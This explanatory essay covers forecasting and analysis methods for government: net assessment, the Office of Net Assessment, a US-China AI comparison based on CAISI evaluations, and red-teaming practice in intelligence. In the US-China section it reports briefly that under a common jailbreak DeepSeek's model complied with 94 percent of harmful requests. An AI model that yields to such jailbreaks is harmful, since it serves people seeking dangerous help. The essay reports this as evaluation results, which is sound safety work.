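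The practical benefit of AI forecasting for a council is lower cost. A team of superforecasters charges thousands of dollars and takes weeks over a problem, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), so few offices could afford to commission one for every briefing. An AI system could update hundreds of short-range forecasts each morning. But a minister usually wants to know what a decision would change, such as how far speeding up permits for power lines would reduce the chance of a shortage. Alexander puts answering conditional questions of this kind first among the abilities that researchers still need to test. The answers are hard to score, whether they come from people or machines, because we can only observe the outcome of the choice the government makes.

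## How net assessment compares a country with its rivals

Competition between states is especially hard to forecast because each side reacts to the other. If the United States tightens its limits on chip exports, China may build more chip factories or write more efficient software, and either response changes how much the limits achieve. Net assessment studies these reactions over many years. Its practitioners make few statements that can be given a Brier score, so the evidence on whether it works is mostly historical.

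### The method

The Pentagon's director of net assessment had to compare the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military capabilities with those of other countries, according to the Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026), an official list of senior posts. The aim was to identify opportunities as well as threats. Andrew Marshall, the first director, developed a method with roughly five steps. The Cold War contest between American bombers and Soviet air defences shows how the steps fit together.

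The assessor begins by choosing a particular competition between the two countries. The question of whether the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union was too broad to answer, so Marshall's office wrote separate assessments of narrower contests, such as the one between their armies in Central Europe. The contest between bombers and air defences is narrower still, and each side's gains and losses in it are fairly easy to describe.

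The office usually looked 20 to 30 years ahead, which is about how long a major weapon stays in service. A comparison over two years depends almost entirely on existing forces, but over 20 years each country's economy, population and technology matter more because they determine what it can build next.

The assessor then describes what each side wants and how it usually behaves. Soviet leaders, for example, remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, had enormous borders to guard and had made air defence a separate branch of the armed forces, with its own generals and budget. They were likely to keep funding air defence even after missiles made bombers less important. An analyst who assumed that Soviet leaders would weigh costs as American leaders did would have missed this.

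The assessor looks in these habits for lasting asymmetries, differences that neither side can easily remove. For example, the United States could threaten the whole Soviet border with a few hundred bombers. The Soviet Union defended it with more than 2,000 interceptor aircraft and roughly 10,000 missile launchers, using money it could otherwise have spent on weapons to attack the United States.

In the last step, the assessor describes the situation without recommending what to do about it. The assessor would tell the defense secretary that American bombers were forcing the Soviet Union into heavy spending, but wouldn't recommend buying a new bomber. Marshall insisted on this in a 1972 memo. An analyst who recommends a weapon acquires a stake in it, and the services that lose money will attack the analysis. In practice, a secretary who reads that bombers are good value can guess what the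 author would buy. A diagnosis is also easier to ignore than a recommendation, because nobody has to reject it formally.

Counting weapons can mislead, though it is quicker than a full net assessment. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in Central Europe than NATO. To judge who would win a war there, an assessor also had to know how well each side trained its crews, which side would mobilise first and whether Polish troops would fight for Moscow.

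A threat report usually concentrates on the rival. The CNAS paper *Red Lines*, published in Chinese translation by Huxiu as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), covers the military, cyber and biological dangers of Chinese AI. It recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, and that allies act together to limit the spread of Chinese systems. A net assessment would give as much space to American weaknesses and Beijing's likely response, and would make no recommendations.

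### What share of its economy did the Soviet Union spend on defence?

The best-documented argument over net assessment was about what share of its gross national product the Soviet Union spent on defence. In the mid-1970s the Soviet government announced a defence budget of about 17 billion roubles a year, which almost no Western analyst believed. The CIA made its own estimate by counting Soviet troops, tanks, ships and aircraft, working out what each would cost in the United States, and converting much of the total into roubles. Until 1976 it put the share at 6 to 8 percent, not much above the American figure.

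That year the agency raised its estimate to between 11 and 13 percent. Most of the increase came from new information about prices, which showed that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than the CIA had thought. The Soviet Union was paying about twice as much as the CIA had believed for the same forces, which suggested weakness at least as strongly as it suggested a faster build-up. Many people in Washington nevertheless took the doubled figure as evidence of a faster build-up, in the same year that an outside panel known as Team B was challenging the CIA's view of Soviet intentions.

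Marshall thought even the new figure was too low, and by the 1980s he was arguing for well over 20 percent. He suspected that the CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy. He also wanted to include costs outside the usual definition of defence, such as subsidies to allies and factory capacity kept idle for wartime. The following example uses invented round numbers to show how both changes raise the percentage.

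| Assumption | Military cost | Size of economy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 100 | 800 | 12.5% |
| Economy a quarter smaller | 100 | 600 | 16.7% |
| Smaller economy, plus 30 in hidden military costs | 130 | 600 | 21.7% |

The share of output spent on defense rises by almost three-quarters although the number of tanks stays the same. The difference mattered a great deal to a defense secretary. A country that spends 7 percent of its output on defense can probably do so indefinitely, while one that spends over 20 percent is depriving its civilian economy of resources, and an opponent can increase the damage by forcing it to spend more.

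Dollar estimates had another flaw. The CIA priced Soviet conscripts at American military wages, so when the United States ended the draft in 1973 and paid its soldiers more, the estimated dollar cost of the Soviet army rose too. Pricing them this way was reasonable for comparing the size of the two forces, but it was a poor measure of the burden on the Soviet economy.

The end of the Cold War didn't fully settle the argument. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that defence spending was 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the earlier official figure but still only 8 or 9 percent of output. In his memoirs he put the military share at 20 percent. Soviet officials had set prices by decree, so even their own records didn't show the true cost. Marshall's estimates were probably closer than the CIA's early ones, and he was right that the burden was a serious Soviet weakness. But his higher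 figures depended on a broad definition of military cost, and everyone's estimates, including his, relied on the CIA's count of actual weapons.

### The Office of Net Assessment

According to CNAS, the office grew out of an agreement between Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, and James Schlesinger, the defense secretary. Marshall, who had worked at RAND and for Kissinger at the White House, ran it until January 2015, when he was 93. James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, took over four months later and is the only other director the office has had in half a century.

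Most accounts put the small office's budget between $10 million and $20 million a year, and much of it went to outside researchers. Marshall told his staff, "We're here to inform, not to please," and the office's reports went directly to senior leaders so that the departments they criticised couldn't dilute them first.

Besides its early work on China, the office is best known for studying precision warfare. Soviet military writers had argued since the late 1970s that sensors, computers and guided missiles together would change how wars were fought. Marshall took the idea seriously, and in 1992 Andrew Krepinevich, then on his staff, wrote an assessment arguing that new weapons wouldn't be enough and that armed forces would also have to reorganise around them. Precision weapons did become central to American warfare, but they didn't make the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan short and decisive,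 as some enthusiasts had hoped. It is hard to say how much the office changed commanders' minds, because they had also just seen guided bombs used in the 1991 Gulf War.

Krepinevich later became one of the office's main defenders. In the article that CNAS carried after the closure order, he credits the office with repeatedly reshaping American strategy, but he is hardly a neutral judge.

Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa was the most persistent critic. Throughout 2020 he wrote to Baker about contracts with Stefan Halper, an academic who had been an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts* (2025), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, quotes Grassley's questions about the office's "contract management and internal controls". The complaint had substance despite its plain political motive,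 because the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that the office hadn't kept proper records of Halper's work.

Grassley's other complaint was that the office had neglected its main job. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reported that he asked Hegseth in February 2025 for information about the net assessments the office had produced since 2007. That is a good question, and the office's defenders usually don't answer it. The successes they cite come mostly from the 1970s to the 1990s, so the office could have been excellent under Schlesinger and ordinary under his later successors.

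Outsiders can't easily find out how often the Office of Net Assessment's work succeeds, because so much of it is secret. The New York Times (2025) quoted Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, who recalled that some reports "went to only one or two consumers". The newspaper also noted that the office took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon avoided, and that some of it brought no tangible or immediate results. A low success rate may be acceptable for such research, but someone still has to know the rate.

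Some of the office's work can be checked without publishing secrets. Contracts leave financial records, and the Pentagon could disclose how many full assessments it completed each year. It has also declassified some Cold War papers. To measure accuracy, reviewers with security clearances could draw a random sample of assessments from, say, 1995 to 2010 and compare their main judgments with what happened. Random sampling would pick up failures as well as successes, whereas the office's admirers have had little reason to recall the failures.

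### Did the office close?

On 13 March 2025, Hegseth ordered the office closed. He moved its civilian staff to other Pentagon jobs, returned its military staff to their services, and directed contracting officials to cancel its contracts. He also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with his priorities. Breaking Defense expected the office to continue in some form.

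Sources disagree about whether the Office of Net Assessment has been restored. An encyclopedia article, *Office of Net Assessment*, says it was "restored with a reduced budget", relying on a Washington Post report of 24 October 2025 whose headline said that Hegseth had restored and downgraded it. But the Department of Defense's list of key officials for June 2026 still puts the directorship under "Former and Disestablished Positions".

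The official list is probably not just out of date, because it includes an October 2025 memo that demoted the Pentagon's privacy official. It also notes where an earlier secretary re-established an abolished post, but it mentions no such step for net assessment and lists nobody in charge of a successor. The official record is therefore firm evidence that the post of director, who advised the secretary personally, no longer exists. It doesn't rule out a smaller unit lower in the hierarchy, which would fit the Post's word "downgrades" and would probably not appear in a list of senior officials. Most likely, Marshall's office has closed and a lesser one now has its name.

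### Comparing American and Chinese AI

A defense secretary would find it more useful to ask which country will gain more economic and military benefit from AI by 2031 than to ask who is winning the AI race. The second question is as unhelpful as asking whether the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union. Five years is short for a net assessment, but it is long enough for new power stations and chip factories to matter, and AI forecasts beyond that diverge too widely to help much.

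American companies use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as they can, while Chinese ones accept some loss of performance for the sake of efficiency, according to Bloomberg Intelligence research reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Leading Chinese developers also tend to publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The top American companies mostly sell access and keep the weights private.

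An assessor would want to know which of these habits will last. Chinese efficiency is partly a response to American chip controls and might fade if chips became plentiful. If the skill remained, China would get more from each additional chip than the United States does.

The clearest American advantage is still computing power, and China's is energy. Comparing the two countries' energy investment in dollars probably understates China's lead, because a dollar buys more construction in China. Dollar prices misled analysts of the Soviet army for the same reason. But extra power stations are less useful to China if it doesn't have enough chips to use the electricity.

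Talent is harder to assign to either country. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked who published at a leading AI conference, found that 47 percent of the top researchers in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China and 18 percent in the United States. But 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. The United States was therefore relying on its rival's universities, and either government could disrupt this through visas or travel restrictions. These figures are four years old and may have changed considerably since.

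### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI, which the president's AI Action Plan directed to evaluate Chinese models, has published the most careful comparisons. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the first, which tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of harmful requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

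By 2026 CAISI was expressing the gap in months. It borrowed a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's probability of solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits these values to the results of many models on many tasks, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. This 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving.

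CAISI measures how far a model lags by finding when American models reached the same ability. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The tests DeepSeek chose had put its model level with American models only two months old. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some tests weren't public, so developers couldn't have trained on those questions. But the eight-month average conceals large differences between subjects. DeepSeek's model scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest and was at most three points behind the best American score on similar ones, while on a private programming test it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

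Later models came closer. The table gives the nearest American equivalent for each.

| Chinese model | Field | Nearest American model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |

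CAISI (2026) published the results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI found something similar for cyber skills, with leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Measuring the lag at release shows the follower at its closest, because the gap then grows every week until its next model arrives.

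The gap was wider on harder tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the Chinese company Moonshot's newest model in a simulated attack on a corporate network. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. When asked to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks, whereas the leading models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could do with them.

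Other sources report the gap as a difference in performance. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. Both figures can be consistent with a six-month lag, because if most models already score above 90 percent on a test, even a large difference in ability moves the score by only a few points. It is also uncertain whether the gap will narrow or widen. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's answers.

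CAISI compares only released models, so its results don't cover anything that companies on either side are keeping private. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the results. When the first DeepSeek results appeared, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, declared that "American AI dominates". It is somewhat reassuring that CAISI has since published a finding less favorable to American companies. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

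### From having models to using them

The country with the best model doesn't necessarily gain the most from it. Suppose American companies release a new capability six months before Chinese ones. If American factories then take three years to put it to use and Chinese factories take two, China benefits first, 30 months after the American release rather than 36. A net assessor would therefore spend at least as much time on adoption as on benchmarks, although the data on adoption are much worse. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, but those downloads may have come from factories or from students trying the models out.

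Low prices help Chinese models spread. Huxiu reports prices up to 17 times lower than those of similar American models. But list prices overstate the saving if a cheap model needs more words to finish a job. When CAISI measured the cost of completed tasks against one small American model, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

When Chinese developers release model weights openly, China gains influence but loses some control over who benefits. A company that builds its products on those weights may come to depend on Chinese developers, and the US government can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But American companies can download it too, and the Chinese government can't easily withdraw it either. Whether this helps China overall depends on how many foreign users stay with Chinese suppliers for later models and paid services.

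An assessor's diagnosis for the defense secretary might be that the United States leads in frontier models chiefly because it has more chips, that the lead is months rather than years, and that slow adoption or a power shortage could cancel it. The most important uncertainty is how much AI will speed up AI research. If the speed-up is small, a six-month lead will stay at six months, and adoption will probably decide the competition. If it is as large as the AI Futures Project's forecasters now believe, the side with more chips can run more automated researchers, and a lead of a few months could grow before the other side has finished installing last year's model in its factories.

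## How red teams challenge an official view

All the analysts studying a rival can share the same false belief. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would attack only to regain all the territory it had lost in 1967. Egypt lacked the forces for that, so analysts discounted signs that it was preparing an offensive (Wagner 2024, *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*). On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked together. The CIA also misjudged the threat, writing in a bulletin dated the same day that neither side seemed bent on starting a war (reprinted in Marchio 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*).

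Red teams exist to catch mistakes like this one. They use five main methods, and the Egyptian case shows what each involves.

### Five methods

A devil's advocate starts with the official judgment, the assumptions behind it and the main evidence, then picks the assumption that looks weakest and builds the best case against it. In September 1973, for example, the obvious target was the belief that Egypt wanted all of Sinai back. If President Sadat would settle for a strip of land along the Suez Canal, his weak air force mattered much less. The advocate presents the case in a memo, which readers may dismiss because they know the author had to disagree. American intelligence managers raised this problem in 1974, when the CIA's director wanted to create such a post. In Marchio's account, some of them told the planners that role-playing drives an advocate to increasingly extreme positions. One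 asked what policymakers should do with a contrary view that nobody had grounds to accept.

In an independent second analysis, a new team judges the same raw evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions, and the two judgments are then compared. This fails if the teams share a source or a premise. In 1973 American analysts knew how confident the Israelis were, so the Americans' agreement added little. The second team can also be less accurate than the first. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan, analysts who were new to the case reviewed the evidence that he lived there. Their lowest estimate was about 40 percent, while some CIA analysts had put it at 90 percent or more. He was there, so the review made the forecast worse.

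Other red teams play the adversary. They need to know the rival's aims, forces and habits, and to be free to choose their own moves. A team playing Sadat might well have proposed crossing the canal and stopping under the cover of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, which is what Sadat did. The method fails when players assume that the rival thinks as they do, or when the organisers overrule an unwelcome result. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by a Pentagon advisory panel, lists Japan's war games before the Battle of Midway as a failure of red teaming. In a game in May 1942, the umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. A senior admiral reversed the ruling on one of them, and the other was sunk but returned for the next stage of the game. Japan lost both carriers, and two others, at Midway a month later.

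In a pre-mortem, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader tells a group to imagine that its plan has already failed. Everyone writes down reasons privately before the group discusses them. In 1973, a leader might have told Israeli officers, "It is 7 October, Egypt is across the canal and we had no warning. Why?" People who would hesitate to predict a failure often find it easier to explain one. The group ends up with a list of causes that the planners can try to prevent. But the list doesn't show which causes are likely, so planners with a long list may not know where to start.

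Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed the fifth method, analysis of competing hypotheses. The CIA teaches it in *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual to help analysts cope with incomplete evidence and their own mental limits. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, then marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help in choosing among them. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, and checks how much that result depends on one or two pieces of evidence. *A Tradecraft Primer* illustrates the method with the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, weighing whether the people responsible were an eccentric cult, a terrorist group, a political movement or criminals. The table shows the method applied to Egypt.

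| Evidence by 5 October 1973 | Exercise or defensive alert | Limited attack | War for all of Sinai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Egyptian exercise near the canal | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Syrian build-up near the Golan Heights | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Egyptian air force too weak to retake Sinai | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Soviet families suddenly leave Egypt and Syria | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

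The weakness of Egypt's air force, which had reassured the Israelis, is evidence against only the largest war. A limited attack is the only explanation that none of the evidence contradicts. But anyone who already knows what happened can choose four pieces of evidence that fit. An analyst at the time could have attributed the Soviet departure to a quarrel between Moscow and Cairo and marked it "consistent" with an exercise. The method also treats weak and strong contradictions much the same and doesn't account for base rates.

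### Israel's devil's advocates

After a state inquiry, the Agranat Commission, examined the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence (AMAN) set up a unit to argue against its own assessments. Soldiers call the unit Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning "on the contrary". To give AMAN competition, Israel also had the Mossad, the foreign ministry, the internal security service Shin Bet and the army's regional commands produce their own analysis.

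*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) praises the unit highly. It describes the unit's officers as experienced, creative and respected by the analysts they criticised. Their memos went directly to the head of AMAN and all major decision-makers. They also wrote papers on sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo against the department's own conclusions, and senior officers didn't hold it against them. Few analysts did, and Kuperwasser suggests this was because official assessments already included their views. That is possible, but he had run the research division for five years, and junior officers who kept quiet because they were nervous would have been very unlikely to tell him so.

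By October 2023 the unit had shrunk to two officers, who could challenge only the research division's assessments, according to the Army Radio report in All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*. A senior AMAN officer whom Wagner cites put the number at one and called talk of a department "lip-service". Either way, the unit was too small to do research on anything like the scale of the division it was supposed to check.

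The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged the prevailing view that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he sent written warnings to military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September. He made the same case at military intelligence's annual strategic review on the 26th, and again the next day in a debate before the head of military intelligence. Hamas attacked ten days after that debate.

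The warning mentioned shootings and kidnappings, but not an invasion. Others in the army had more precise evidence. Women soldiers watching the border had reported Hamas drilling with drones and paragliders, and an analyst in the signals intelligence unit had matched the drills to a captured plan for attacking border posts and villages. Wagner could not establish whether the devil's advocate had seen any of this. A red team that works only from finished assessments can question their logic but is unlikely to find what they left out.

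Competition among agencies didn't help either. Shin Bet and the Mossad looked at the same raw intelligence and also concluded that Hamas was deterred. Agreement among three agencies must have made that conclusion look more reliable than it was. The night before the attack, officers discussed warnings of an infiltration and sent a few counter-terrorism teams, but didn't call up reserves or alert the border posts.

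This account should be treated with some caution. The officer described his warnings in a letter written in December 2023, when people had reason to claim they had been right, although his September notes can be checked. Wagner suspects that someone chose the leaks to keep attention on the army and away from politicians. Nobody has published how often the unit had warned of attacks that never came, so it is hard to judge how much weight a general should have given this warning.

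Official findings nevertheless support the broad picture. The army's investigation listed a lack of critical internal review among the causes, according to the Center for Israel Education (2025). A review committee found that the army already had good enough information to raise an alert (Israel National News). AMAN has since enlarged the unit, let it challenge every part of the intelligence branch and put a brigadier general in charge. The higher rank should get the unit's head into more meetings, but an AMAN chief who dislikes contrary opinions can still ignore a brigadier general. The head of AMAN in 2023 had a reputation for disliking them with at least one of his officers.

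### Team B

The 1973 war also led William Colby, the CIA's director, to ask for an "automatic challenge" to the agencies' consensus. His staff studied the idea for more than a year and found that most managers opposed it. George Carver, who oversaw the national estimates, objected that although majorities are sometimes wrong, it is rash to assume they always are. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually important, plainly controversial or likely to do great damage if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

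The challenge best remembered in Washington came from outside the CIA. In August 1975 the president's board of intelligence advisers, which thought the CIA was underrating Soviet strategic forces, asked for a second analysis. William Colby, the CIA director, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The existing analysts became Team A. Bush and a committee of the board picked three B teams from outside, one each for Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives.

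The first two teams worked cooperatively and attracted no publicity. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was made up largely of people who already distrusted détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. Its subject was much broader than the military question the board first proposed. Its members wrote a long attack on the CIA's methods and conclusions, somebody leaked it, and opponents of détente used it in public. Later evidence allows a rough check of their claims.

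| B team claim in 1976 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA assumed too readily that Soviet leaders reasoned like American ones | Soviet military writings and war plans did differ sharply from American ideas about deterrence | Largely right |
| Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war | Their generals planned for one, but former officials later described leaders who feared it and doubted that anyone could win | Partly right |
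| Soviet missiles were more accurate than the CIA believed | The CIA raised its estimates, then cut its figure for one of the main missiles in 1985 | Mostly wrong |
| The Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had about 235 | Wrong |
| It might already have a new way of finding submarines without using sound | No system that threatened American submarines came to light | Wrong |

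The reasoning behind the submarine claim was worse than the claim itself. Pipes's team had no evidence of such a system, but suggested that the lack of evidence might mean the Soviet Union had deployed one secretly, an argument that no discovery could have counted against.

Team A's record wasn't good either. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates had overstated the speed of Soviet strategic modernisation in nearly every year from 1974 to 1986, so the B teams were pushing the estimates further in the wrong direction. They had some reason to think the estimates were too low, because in the 1960s the CIA had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

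Heuer, who favoured structured debate, said that Team B brought to mind "predictable failure and entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries". Much of the trouble came from the choice of members and the question. Asking "What are Soviet objectives?" mostly led to quarrels. Both sides could have been scored on their answers to narrower questions, such as how many Backfire bombers there would be in 1984.

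### The CIA Red Cell

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet ordered the agency to create a group that would "think unconventionally". The group, called the Red Cell, started within days. It was to write short, thought-provoking papers that were not to be treated as the agency's considered view. This answered the old complaint that a devil's advocate confuses readers, because officials could read a Red Cell paper without wondering whether the CIA had changed its view.

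Outsiders have seen few of the papers, but WikiLeaks published two from 2010. One covers how other countries might respond if they came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, after several Americans had taken part in plots abroad. The other covers how European support for the war in Afghanistan might collapse, and includes arguments that could appeal to French and German voters. Both are short and readable, and they address questions that an analyst assigned to one country might never ask. The second also moves from challenging a judgment to advising on persuasion.

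Neither paper contains much that could be scored for accuracy, and there is no public record of decisions that Red Cell papers changed. The Red Cell existed in October 2002, when American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and whatever it wrote didn't prevent that mistake. Congress responded to the failures over Iraq and the September 2001 attacks with a 2004 law that required the new director of national intelligence to have analysts' conclusions red-teamed.

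### What a red team needs

The Defense Science Board looked at red teams across the Pentagon and some in business, and judged the Pentagon's record "mixed at best". Its members had served on red teams and said they had rarely received a clear statement of the team's purpose.

Much of their advice concerns the distance between a red team and the people it challenges, whom soldiers call the blue team. A red team that gets too close starts to guess what its sponsor wants to hear, while one that stays too far away doesn't understand the plan and becomes "just another sideline critic", in the board's phrase. The Pentagon already had plenty of those. The board wanted a senior official to protect the team from retaliation and make others respond to its findings, though not necessarily accept them. In return, the team had to keep its findings confidential, which Pipes's team failed to do. Israel's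 unit had a distribution list for its reports but too few staff, and its boss reportedly wasn't listening.

Officials often call in a red team too late, when they have spent so much that changing course would be humiliating. But a heavy-handed challenge early on can kill a good idea before anyone has developed it. The board also warned that many talented people have the wrong temperament for the work. It considered the organisation's culture the most important factor, and noted that organisations most in need of a red team tend to be unable to tolerate one.

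Its best example was a Navy programme that began in the early 1970s to look for ways an enemy might find American missile submarines, and was still running three decades later. The programme had steady funding, detailed access to the submarines' secrets, and a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order repairs. Submarine detection also depends mostly on physics, so a test at sea could settle a disagreement. Disputes about a foreign leader's intentions can seldom be settled by a test.

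Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. The missile-defence agency asked small groups of young engineers to defeat American defences using commercial parts and no secret information. Several of their devices worked in flight tests, but the board couldn't tell whether the exercise had much effect on the programme. In the Millennium Challenge war game of 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, playing the enemy, sank much of the American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. The board concluded that the game had become more of a demonstration than an experiment.

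These recommendations are sensible, but they are based on discussions among experienced people. The board didn't measure whether teams that met its conditions made more accurate judgments than teams that didn't.

### What experiments have found

Official inquiries, Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry among them, go on recommending red teams, so it matters whether the methods work when researchers test them.

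Assigned dissent seems to be weaker than sincere dissent. In 2001 the Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth, with Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who faced any of the advocates. In a companion experiment, the devil's advocate led people to think of further arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they treated the exercise as practice in defending themselves.

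A larger German experiment measured whether groups got the right answer. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision and split the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all first favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members first disagreed did significantly better, even when every member was wrong, because they shared and discussed more of what they knew. Disagreeing groups did better still when one member already favoured the right candidate.

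Assigned advocates are still better than nothing. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies of business decisions found that people decided better when they received a devil's advocate's critique along with an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. Having someone argue for a complete opposing plan showed no such advantage. Most of the participants were students making decisions for invented companies, so they had no boss to fear disagreeing with.

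A minister can't order officials to disagree sincerely, but can find someone who already does. Team B shows that sincerity alone isn't enough, because its members were sincere but shared a strong view, and so had few disagreements among themselves to correct their mistakes. The German results suggest putting people with different doubts in the same group.

The pre-mortem has less evidence behind it. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a flu epidemic. The pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its advantages and drawbacks did. Lower confidence helps if planners are overconfident, but the experiment couldn't show whether the students' lower confidence was more accurate.

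Analysis of competing hypotheses has had the most direct tests, with disappointing results.

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lehner and colleagues, 2008 | 24 people, some of them experienced analysts | Less bias towards a favoured explanation, but only among those without analytical experience |
| Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019 | 50 intelligence analysts, assigned at random to use the method or not | Mixed evidence on bias, and possibly more inconsistency and error; trained analysts skipped some steps |
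| Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018 | Newly trained analysts and untrained ones from the same intake | Trained analysts judged the usefulness of evidence better, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate |

In the third study, the researchers also tried a remedy that required no training. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. A council with several analysts could use a spreadsheet to do the same calculations in an afternoon.

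Procedures meant to correct bias may have a more basic problem. Welton Chang and colleagues (2018) argued that biases come in opposing pairs, so a technique that makes analysts less confident helps only those who were overconfident. Mandel and Barnes found that the Canadian intelligence analysts whose forecasts they scored were underconfident, so making them list more objections could have pushed their probabilities further from the truth.

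Wagner, who teaches these techniques to intelligence students, accepts that they don't eliminate some biases but still defends them because they move analysts away from intuition and leave a record that others can check. An officer who wanted to dismiss the warnings from Gaza would have had to write down why. This defense is fair, but it supports the techniques as a way of holding analysts to account, while agencies usually promote them as a way of being right. Agencies could have settled much of this question by now, but RAND found that they strongly promoted structured techniques while making little effort to learn whether the techniques improved their work. RAND suggested periodic reviews of finished reports to see which techniques helped. Comparing those reports with what later happened would also show whether the techniques made them more accurate.

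### A sample brief on AI disclosure

Suppose a technology minister's emergency plan assumes that "companies will disclose dangerous capabilities in time". This assumption meets all three of General Wilson's tests because it is important, disputed and damaging if wrong. The following is an imaginary brief against it.

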